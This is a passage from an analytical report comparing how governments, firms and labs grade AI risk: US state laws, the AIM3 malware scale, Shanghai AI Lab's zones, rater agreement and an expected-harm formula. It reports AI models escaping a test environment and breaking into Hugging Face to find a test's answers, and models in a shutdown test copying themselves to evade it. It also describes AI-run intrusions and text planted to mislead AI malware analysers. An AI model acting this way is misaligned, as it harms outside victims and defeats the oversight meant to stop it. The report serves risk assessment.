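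California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish the required documents or report a critical safety incident, makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The last condition gives a company's thresholds some legal force, because the state can enforce a promise to secure a model at a given level. It also rewards modest promises, because a careful company with detailed thresholds takes on more legal risk than a vague one. Publication is supposed to counter this by exposing weak frameworks to criticism, and $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size anyway.

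In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Whether a model could be released would have depended on that risk, regardless of what the company's own framework contained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

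Both laws set a minimum level of harm for a catastrophe but define no levels above it. An accident that injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills millions both count as catastrophic, so a company can use the definitions to decide which dangers to consider but not to rank them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher minimum, so a company that calls a risk "catastrophic" could be using either standard.

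### Comparative scores in the United States

The US federal government's AI testing body has published comparisons between models rather than capability levels. The body, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks but did not assign any model a capability level.

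AISI also sometimes grades models relative to other models. It found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This comparison helps a government estimate how long it has before anyone can download a capability that companies now restrict. But a score relative to another model doesn't show whether either is dangerous, and both could improve greatly while the gap stayed the same.

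Published comparisons have also become scarce. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November on ABC News, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The center has no permanent leader, and its allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration may have unpublished grades. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret federal framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework and received 132 pages of records, which by Marcus's account revealed it only "very partly". If the framework contains levels, developers may be working to both their own public scale and a government scale that outsiders cannot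 compare with it.

The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment on 24 November. Common methods would make the results of uplift studies easier to compare, but companies would still decide how much uplift is too much.

### What public bodies fix and what they leave open

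| Body or law | What it fixes | What it leaves to companies |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test tasks and human comparisons | Thresholds and responses |
| EU Code | Four risks to assess and the procedure for writing tiers | The number, position and content of the tiers |
| SB 53 and RAISE | A minimum harm, published frameworks and incident reports | Capability thresholds and how likely a harm must be |
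| CAISSI | Benchmark comparisons and draft guidance on uplift | Levels, unless the secret framework sets them |

Public bodies have standardised some measurements, some definitions of harm and many procedures, but not a way to convert a test result into an amount of harm. Such a conversion would make levels in different domains comparable. A British official can learn that a model completes expert cyber tasks, and a Californian official can look up what counts as a catastrophe, but neither has a public rule for relating the test result to the definition.

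In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and hoped instead to develop practices with them that could later inform formal standards. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, identifies ten gaps in British regulation. The first is the need to define the harms and acceptable risks, the second is the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, and a later one is the lack of a power to stop.

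The committee sensibly puts a public standard for when to stop a model before the power to do so, because that power is hard to use fairly without the standard. For now, AISI, a public body, assesses models against its own tests and against risk thresholds that the developers chose.

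## Recorded Future: grading AI malware by how attackers use it

Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence firm, grades malicious software on a five-level scale called the AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3). Threat-intelligence firms sell information about hackers to the organisations that defend against them. They start from what attackers have already done, while AISI and the AI developers grade what a model could do.

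Recorded Future proposed the scale in *AI Malware*, which covers cases up to November 2025 and defines AI malware as malicious or offensive software whose development or behaviour depends on generative AI.

| Level | Name | What happens at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experimenting | Attackers, researchers or academics build prototypes and toy examples |
| 2 | Adopting | Attackers use AI for familiar work, such as writing phishing emails and code |
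| 3 | Optimizing | Attackers call on a model during the attack, for example to generate commands |
| 4 | Transforming | Attackers build frameworks in which AI plans several steps and uses tools, with a person involved |
| 5 | Scaling | AI agents run whole campaigns at scale with no human oversight |

Recorded Future (2026) said it developed AIM3 "to separate hype from signal" for defenders, such as a company's head of security. Between July and November 2025, defenders read four separate reports of a "first-ever" AI attack, and other researchers dismissed many of the claims as academic, experimental or underwhelming. Recorded Future concluded that 2025 was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations.

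AIM3 does not attach required actions to its levels, so a model developer could not use a grade to find out what to do next. Recorded Future advises defenders to log their organisation's use of AI services and block unapproved ones, but it doesn't tie this advice to particular levels.

### What moves a case up the scale

Recorded Future published eleven gradings: three at level 1, three at level 2, four at level 3 and one at level 4. The table shows eight of them.

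| Case | What it was | Level |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Experimental malware that used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code | 1 |
| PromptLock | Prototype ransomware that used a language model to examine files and write ransom notes | 1 |
| FRUITSHELL | A remote-access script with text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse malware | 2 |
| OSSTUN | Software for controlling hacked machines, which a state-sponsored group developed using Gemini | 2 |
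| LAMEHUG | Data-stealing malware that asked a model for commands while it ran | 3 |
| HexStrike-AI | An open-source framework in which AI agents operate security-testing tools | 3 |
| S1ngularity | Tampered software packages that used AI to help steal credentials | 3 |
| Espionage campaign reported by Anthropic | Chinese state hackers used Claude Code to carry out much of an intrusion | 4 |

PromptLock and LAMEHUG both used a model while they ran, which fits the definition of level 3. Recorded Future put LAMEHUG at level 3 but PromptLock at level 1, mainly because of who built them and why. PromptLock turned out to be a proof of concept for an academic paper, while Ukraine's computer emergency team linked LAMEHUG, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

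Recorded Future put HexStrike-AI, a tool for security testers, at level 3 because it calls on language models and uses agents, not because of intent. Villager, another testing framework, is also at level 3, even though Recorded Future describes it as "AI-native", a term it uses to define level 4. The firm may have wanted to see a real operation before assigning level 4, but it did not give that reason.

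Whether an attack works also seems to affect its grade, perhaps by a whole level. Someone planted instructions to delete users' data in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, but syntax errors stopped them from working. Recorded Future graded this case 2, citing the faulty implementation, and graded S1ngularity 3 for its "successful use" of language models.

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in human control. According to Recorded Future, the espionage campaign did not reach level 5 because it needed about 10% human intervention at some decision points.

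AIM3 therefore uses one number to measure at least three things: the intent behind the software, how far attackers have integrated AI into an attack, and how little they supervise it. Suppose a university laboratory builds malware that plans and completes an attack on the laboratory's own test network without supervision. The malware belongs at level 1 for intent and near level 5 for autonomy, and AIM3 has no rule for combining the two. A single number suits AIM3's purpose, since a head of security who reads about the first AI ransomware can quickly learn that it was a prototype. But someone who sees only a rating of level 1 can't tell whether the technology was crude or its developers meant no harm.

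### Why maturity is not capability

A capability level describes a model, while a maturity level describes what attackers did with it, so a weak model can be part of a mature operation. LAMEHUG reached level 3 using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a fairly small coding model that anyone could download, while PROMPTFLUX stayed at level 1 using Gemini, one of the leading model families.

Impressive work by a strong model can also get a low AIM3 level. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a malware framework that one developer built with a commercial AI coding tool. Analysts first took it for the work of a coordinated team. Check Point concluded that AI-assisted malware development "has reached operational maturity", yet Recorded Future placed the AI malware of early 2026 at levels 1 to 3. These findings are compatible because Check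 Point was judging the finished software, while AIM3 levels depend on where in the operation attackers use AI. Writing code is a level 2 activity however good the code is, so VoidLink would probably get the same grade as OSSTUN. A model that replaces a team of programmers could therefore rank no higher than one that edits phishing emails.

Attackers can also use the same family of models at very different levels of maturity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The espionage campaign used 30 catalogued attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It was more mature largely because the attackers had built software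 around Claude that let it carry out one stage of the attack after another.

Observed misuse can set a lower limit on a model's capability but not an upper one. If attackers have used a model to run most of an intrusion, the model can do at least that much with their tools and help. But some strong models will never appear in the gradings, because their developers keep them private or because safeguards prevent misuse. The lack of a level 5 case in 2025 was therefore weak evidence about what models could do.

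### Candidates for level 5

When Recorded Future published the original gradings, it knew of no verified level 5 activity. In *Emerging AI Threats*, it had judged that fully automated, complex operations were beyond the best models of the time. Its *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* still placed the AI malware of that half-year at levels 1 to 3 as a group. It did not individually grade new cases such as PromptSpy, a probable proof of concept that used Gemini to interpret a phone's screen and keep itself running.

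Other evidence from 2026 suggests that prototypes far outnumbered working attacks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed 405 AI-linked malware samples and found that only 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use.

The closest case to a level 5 grading was an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, both running with reduced safeguards. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* placed them at "the highest level of autonomy" in AIM3. It did not use the words "level 5", but that is the only level with no human involved.

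This grading is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Level 5 describes attackers who build systems to run campaigns, but here the models were trying to pass a test and nobody intended an attack. PromptLock stayed at level 1 because it was research, and this incident also came from research, although it had a real victim. Recorded Future also graded the models rather than the operation, so it was using a maturity scale to describe capability. The phrase "level of autonomy" may avoid the problem, because it refers to only one of the things AIM3 combines and leaves out intent. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* stressed the unusual test conditions and cautioned that the incident "does not prove that autonomous cybercrime has arrived at scale".

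Another candidate that month was JadePuffer, an extortion campaign discovered by the security company Sysdig (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*). An AI agent carried out the technical work, from the break-in to the ransom note. But Sysdig later clarified that a person had set up and directed the operation, provided its infrastructure and chosen the victim, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*). Someone had also separately obtained and supplied the credentials for the victim's database. If occasional human decisions kept the espionage campaign at level 4, JadePuffer should not rank above it.

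A case that Google disclosed on 16 November 2026 fits level 5 better. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that finds flaws in widely used software and exploits them automatically. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack in which no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Unlike the Hugging Face incident and JadePuffer, this case combines hostile users, outside targets and an unattended attack.

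Even so, someone had to configure the system, and a file in it had instructions for entering the keys for AI services. AIM3's definition does not specify where preparation ends and human oversight begins. If setup counts as oversight, no criminal attack is ever likely to reach level 5. If it doesn't, JadePuffer has a stronger claim to that level than it first appears, depending on how closely its operator directed the agent.

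### Other ways to grade misuse

An older scale, the Breakout Scale, grades influence operations, which covertly try to sway public opinion, by how far they spread. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published it in 2020. It has six categories. A category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. An operation reaches category 4 when the mainstream media pick it up, category 5 when celebrities amplify it, and category 6 when it prompts a policy response or a call for violence. OpenAI uses the scale in its reports on misuse of its models. In May 2024 it described five operations and rated them all category 2 or lower.

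The Breakout Scale ignores how an operation uses AI, which makes it more useful than AIM3 for judging whether AI helps. A single forged letter that misleads a government can reach the highest category, while an operation stays in the lowest categories if it generates thousands of articles that reach nobody. Spread is only a rough guide to harm, because a widely shared story may change few minds, but it is a better guide than AIM3's levels, which an operation can climb by automating a step without doing more damage.

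Guru and colleagues grade the people who misuse Claude for cyberattacks. Their AI Risk Enablement Score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The espionage campaign scored 100. The highest of the score's four tiers is "critical", which describes a user or technique rather than a model, as OpenAI's Critical does.

Guru and colleagues add the components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each component has a maximum of ten. A hostile user who got a lot of help from Claude but has no known victim might score 9, 9 and 0, and a middling user 5, 5 and 5. The first user ranks higher if the scores are added (18 to 15) but lower if they are multiplied (0 to 125). Addition makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, since the first user may attack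 soon. It is less suitable for estimating expected harm, which is a product, and the researchers accept that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. This may reflect worsening misuse, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures may not represent all misuse of Claude.

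*A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, separates attacks that use AI from attacks that target it. It then sorts the uses into categories by how much the AI does, without numbering them. In "AI-generated" attacks, a model produces something, such as a fake website, and a person takes over. In "AI-augmented" attacks, such as LAMEHUG, a model helps while the attack is under way. In "AI-orchestrated" attacks, such as the espionage campaign, a person sets the goal and the AI carries out the steps. Sophos calls this "a gradient of autonomy", so the categories are ordered, but not by how dangerous they are.

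The first division shows a weakness in AIM3. AIM3 puts both FRUITSHELL and OSSTUN at level 2, although FRUITSHELL's hidden text is aimed at defenders' AI tools and the group behind OSSTUN used AI to write its software. Sophos warns that a count of "AI-related incidents" means little if it mixes such different things. Sophos also puts an agent that runs a whole attack in the same category as one that takes over partway through, because the implications for defenders are similar. If that is right, the argument over who first reached level 5 matters less to AIM3's intended readers than the headlines suggest.

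A numbered tier may not measure danger at all. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that Cisco's threat researchers use to sort suspected AI malware into three tiers. Tier 1 means that a file contains traces of AI, tier 2 that the traces suggest operational use, and tier 3 that they match a known family of malware. A higher tier means a more specific identification, so a harmless prototype from a known family could outrank a dangerous new program.

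### Biology and autonomy

All five schemes deal with cyberattacks, fraud or influence operations, and AIM3 in particular would work badly for biology. If someone consulted a chatbot at every stage of making a pathogen but did all the laboratory work by hand, the nearest equivalent would be level 2, even if the attack killed thousands. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds treat this kind of help as a central danger. Evidence would also be harder to collect, because analysts can take apart malware they find on a victim's computer, but the only trace of AI in a biological plot might be a conversation in the AI developer's private logs.

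For autonomy, a scale built around attackers leaves out what Recorded Future considered the greater concern in the Hugging Face incident, which was that the models' operators had not monitored them well enough or prepared to stop them. The models took roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed, over four and a half days. Hugging Face's security systems connected the warning signs, but the alert was not rated serious enough to wake the response team in time. AIM3 could give the same autonomy grade to a model shut down after a minute and one that kept going for days. A scale for autonomy incidents would need to record how much access a system gained and how long people took to stop it, whether or not anyone meant harm.

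## Do different raters give the same model the same level?

AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could take over a simulated corporate network. The two models got comparable scores. Their developers' ratings cannot be compared, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cyber, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold and so gave Mythos Preview no level.

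An attack on the network, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit for the shorter tasks from which AISI calculates task lengths. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped it.

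Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network that the older one had failed to complete. Its results don't correct the earlier ones, because they describe a different version of the model. A capability level assigned to "Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions despite their different results.

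Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with one from about 26% to 88%. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, luck alone would split the nine at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough, which should at least direct runs to the tests that need them.

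Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though the model had no cyber level. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software were among those working to secure that software before comparable tools became more widely available. These limits on access were tighter than OpenAI's framework requires for a model at High, which can be released publicly with adequate safeguards. Someone who knew only the two companies' levels could not have predicted this.

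### Shanghai's zones and the developers' ratings

Developers usually grade their own models, so their ratings seldom overlap. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, graded 18 models from seven developers on one scale. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable danger. Green models are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers must suspend development or deployment of red models. No model was red in any domain.

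The table compares these zones with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own decisions on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and o4-mini, three of the four models from those companies that Shanghai tested. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, its lower set of protections. OpenAI released its two models before it had rated any model High.

| Domain | Shanghai's zones, July 2025 | Developers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | All green | Below High at OpenAI; no threshold at Anthropic |
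| Biological and chemical | Could not rule out yellow for most models | Below High at OpenAI; ASL-2 at Anthropic |
| AI research | All green | Below High at OpenAI; ASL-2 at Anthropic |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | No threshold at OpenAI; a checkpoint at Anthropic |

The raters appear to agree on AI research partly because they use similar names for different things. Shanghai's test for "uncontrolled AI R&D" checked whether models secretly pursue other goals while seeming to share their developers' goals. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed how much research a model could do. An excellent researcher with no hidden goals would correctly be rated green by Shanghai and High by OpenAI.

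In biology, Shanghai was the more cautious rater. In one of its tests, BioLP-Bench, a model must find the error that would make a laboratory protocol fail. Human experts scored 38.4%, and both o4-mini (45.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (44.6%) did better. On another test of protocol troubleshooting, no model matched the experts' 79%, and Sonnet 4 scored 63.9%. Shanghai treated its tests as proxies and wrote that firmer claims would need detailed study of the threats, so its yellow rating was precautionary. Anthropic also put the stronger Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, but it did not do the same for Sonnet 4. Since Shanghai meant yellow as an early warning, it may simply have set a lower threshold.

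Google's ratings are harder to use here because Shanghai tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the model that had set off Google's cyber alert was apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Disagreeing about the result or about the line

Two raters can give the same model different levels because they got different test results or because they set the boundary in different places. Claude Sonnet 4's results on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, show how much test results can differ. Shanghai proposed placing a model in the yellow zone for cyber if it solved more than 40% of the exercises.

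| Source of the result | Share solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Zone by Shanghai's line |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | 22.5% | Green |
| TakeoverBench | 35% | Green |
| Anthropic, as summarised in *Claude 4* | 56% (22 of 39) | Yellow |

TakeoverBench is a website that collects test results relevant to an AI takeover, and *Claude 4* is a technical primer on Anthropic's models. All three figures are for the same model on essentially the same test. Even raters who accepted Shanghai's line would have disagreed about which zone the model was in.

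The number of attempts may explain much of the gap. Shanghai ran each exercise once, with at most 30 messages and Sonnet 4's extended reasoning switched off. A model with a 10% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Shanghai allowed five attempts in its other cyber test, PACEbench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7%, below the proposed yellow line of 50%.

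On self-replication, by contrast, raters could agree on every result and still disagree about the level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* v1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai laboratory's later edition, reports a test in which models were told to keep a service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The researchers recorded whether the model launched at least one new copy, and whether it escaped the threat by setting up a separate deployment. Mistral Small 3.1 launched a copy every time but never escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, did both 70% of the time. A rater who counts any new copy as replication will therefore rank Mistral's model as more dangerous, while one who requires an escape will rank Claude higher.

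Shanghai's cyber lines are also a poor test of the models it rated, because the laboratory proposed them "based on our empirical evaluation results" and so already knew that every model was on the safe side. The lines are still useful for judging later models. The green rating in cyber was less firm than it sounds, since the laboratory said it could not rule out that leading models had crossed the yellow lines, and recommended extra safeguards for any that came close.

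The later edition cannot settle the disagreement over biology because it did not retest biological or chemical risks. In it, Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that current risks were "manageable", but their summary table gives no zones. TakeoverBench lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55% on Cybench, well above the 2025 yellow line, though the model might have scored lower under Shanghai's tighter limits.

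### How to measure agreement

To measure agreement, two raters have to grade the same cases with the same labels. Suppose raters A and B each place ten models at one of three levels, with these results.

| | B: level 1 | B: level 2 | B: level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: level 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| A: level 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A: level 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The two raters agree on the seven models along the diagonal, so their raw agreement is 70%. This figure is not corrected for chance. Two raters who put most models at level 1 without looking at them would also agree quite often.

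Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Rater A uses the three levels for 50%, 40% and 10% of models, and rater B for 50%, 30% and 20%. If they assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 39% of models. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.70 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters reached about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

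Kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, although a one-level difference is usually less serious than a two-level difference. Linearly weighted kappa gives half credit for a one-level difference on a three-level scale. With half credit for the three models on which the raters differ by one level, observed agreement rises to 0.85. Chance agreement also rises, to 0.62, so the weighted kappa is (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.61.

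Giving half credit for a one-level difference assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which an ordinal scale does not establish. Another common version squares the distances and gives three-quarters credit, which would raise the figure to about 0.72 for the same ratings. The weights should depend on what each level triggers. If level 3 halts development and level 2 only adds a filter, a disagreement between those two levels is serious and should get little credit.

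Ten models is also a very small sample, so a rough 95% interval around the kappa of 0.51 runs from about 0.04 to 0.97, or from almost no agreement beyond chance to almost complete agreement. In cyber, Shanghai put every model at one level. If a second rater put them all at that same level, chance agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Calculating a kappa for OpenAI and Shanghai would also require deciding whether Shanghai's yellow corresponds to OpenAI's High, which is itself a disagreement about where to draw the lines.

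### Evidence from software flaws

The nearest good evidence comes from computer security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of software flaws. A rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into one of five bands, from "none" to "critical". The system's designers intended the score to be the same whoever calculates it.

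Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each scored four security problems, from a set of eight, based on short descriptions. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of their original problems again from the same descriptions, mixed with two new ones. The severity band changed in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings, or about 43%, and 68% of the 59 people changed the band for at least one problem.

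Some questions were hard to answer consistently. Two flaws involved opening a malicious PDF, one in Google Chrome and the other in Adobe Acrobat. The official guidance treats the Chrome flaw as a network attack and the Acrobat flaw as a local one. About 30% of participants gave the wrong answer for Chrome and about 40% for Acrobat. The choice between network and local alone accounts for the difference between the official scores of 8.8 and 7.8, although both fall in the "high" band. Another question asks whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on it for all five flaws the researchers examined, with agreement close to zero.

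Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Participants who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Finn's coefficient, which also depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale. Participants were about as divided over the Chrome flaw as over a flaw that lets an attacker intercept traffic, but the coefficient was 0.33 for the first and about 0.75 for the second. The two popular answers for the second flaw were next to each other on the scale, so the disagreement lowered the coefficient less.

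AI ratings should be steadier than the ratings in this study, so the 68% figure does not apply directly to them. The researchers deliberately chose flaws and questions that experts had called troublesome, and the participants worked from short descriptions. The participants' median assessment in their ordinary jobs took five minutes. An AI developer may spend weeks testing a model, and several people review the rating.

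Other differences suggest that AI raters may agree less than the CVSS participants did. Every participant who scored a given flaw had the same description, while AI raters often run different tests on different versions of a model. CVSS also splits the judgement into eight questions and combines the answers with a fixed formula, whereas OpenAI's staff must decide in a single step whether help to a novice is "meaningful". The finding about wording applies best to AI ratings. Experienced professionals with identical evidence and a published standard still disagreed when the standard's terms were unclear, and AI rating terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "severe" are no clearer.

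### Why raters disagree

In cyber, how raters run a test probably affects the result more than anything else. The five proprietary models Shanghai tested on Cybench scored within about five percentage points of each other in their best configurations, but Shanghai's and Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 34 points. Even if part of that gap has another explanation, a rater's choice of set-up could easily outweigh the differences between leading models.

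The set-up includes how hard a rater tries to draw out a model's ability. In Shanghai's tests, even strong models such as o4-mini failed some exercises because they ran out of messages. A low limit is a poor basis for ruling out danger, because an attacker who is making progress will not stop after 30 messages. Shanghai could still reasonably argue that a fixed limit treats all models alike.

The computing budget has a similar effect. Limited to 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 did not always complete one of AISI's longest tasks, but it succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI also found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. If that continues, a rater with a small computing budget will underestimate each new generation of models by more than the one before.

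Ratings also depend on the rater's access to the model. Shanghai tested the proprietary models through ordinary customer interfaces, and its scores for hazardous biological knowledge reflected refusals as well as knowledge. A developer can test a version that does not refuse, but an outside rater who gets a refusal may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge, and will tend to rate it lower than its developer would. AISI often gets access before release, which helps, but a rating can still go out of date while the model's name stays the same, as the newer version of Mythos Preview showed.

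Wording probably causes more disagreement in biology than in cyber, because biology raters have to decide how much indirect evidence is enough. Shanghai and Anthropic both accepted that a model might deserve the higher rating without proof, but they disagreed about which models were close enough to the threshold for this to apply.

The effect of commercial interest is the hardest to measure, partly because it can push a rating in either direction. A high rating brings expensive safeguards and may delay a release, but it also advertises a powerful product. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview clearly went further than earlier models, which counters part of the accusation.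 But its first version and GPT-5.5 took over the network equally often, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous.

Outside raters have interests as well. AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access and so might be reluctant to embarrass them, but it later supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical. Concordia AI wrote the framework behind Shanghai's zones with the laboratory, and has since written another with Z.AI, a Chinese developer (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Working with a developer gives a rater useful expertise and is not evidence of bias.

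A rater's stake in the outcome is more likely to affect a rating through small choices than through false results. One participant in the CVSS study, who had no obvious stake in the flaw being scored, admitted to picking an arbitrary answer to force a low score because the honest answers gave a result that seemed too high. A developer has a large stake when it chooses how many attempts to allow or which of two biology tests to emphasise.

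### Would fixed tests help?

Some of these disagreements would shrink if all raters used the same tests, but Claude Sonnet 4 received three very different scores on Cybench, which was already a fixed public test. Raters would also have to use the same number of attempts, tools, computing budget and model version, and agree on whether the model may refuse tasks.

A fixed set-up becomes less accurate as models improve. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. The best models also now score nearly the same on its longest tasks. Answers to public tests may also end up in a model's training data. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* explains that the company wrote extra hacking challenges to check that Claude's improvement on public ones was genuine. Private challenges solve the problem of leaked answers, but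 outsiders cannot check them.

A fixed test can also produce consistent grades that don't measure capability. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that uses public benchmarks to grade nine developers on the risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic gets the highest overall grade, a B+, and Mistral the lowest, an F+. One of the benchmarks asks models directly for help with chemical or biological harm and fails any that explain how to do the task. A highly capable model that always refuses would therefore score better on this benchmark than a weak model that tries to help. Two people running this system should get similar grades, but the grades would not show which model could do more damage if someone removed its safeguards.

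A test also can't determine where the threshold should be. Raters could agree that a model solves 45% of Cybench and still disagree about whether that calls for controlled deployment, because that depends on how the exercises relate to real attacks and how much risk is acceptable.

AISI, Shanghai and a few developers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by grading the same models twice. They would first use one shared file of results and one set of definitions, so any differences would come from how they interpreted the evidence and the definitions. They would then grade the models again from their own tests, and the additional disagreement would show how much the levels depend on who runs the tests and how.

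## An attempt to put the domains on one scale of expected harm

Raters who agree about a test result still need a basis for deciding where to set the threshold. They could use expected harm, setting the thresholds for cyber and biology at the same amount of added damage.

The most direct attempt to put the domains on one scale is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues published in July 2026. They propose a common minimum threshold for all developers, measured by a shared procedure, though companies could still adopt stricter ones. They argue that without this minimum, a company can claim to be as careful as its rivals while using a weaker or vaguer threshold, which pressures the others to relax theirs.

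### The formula

Anterola and colleagues divide each kind of misuse into routes to harm, such as phishing or ransomware. For each route they calculate expected harm from the yearly number of attempts (*N*), the chance of success (*P*) and the harm of a success (*h*). They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without AI, then add up the differences:

added harm = sum over all routes of (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

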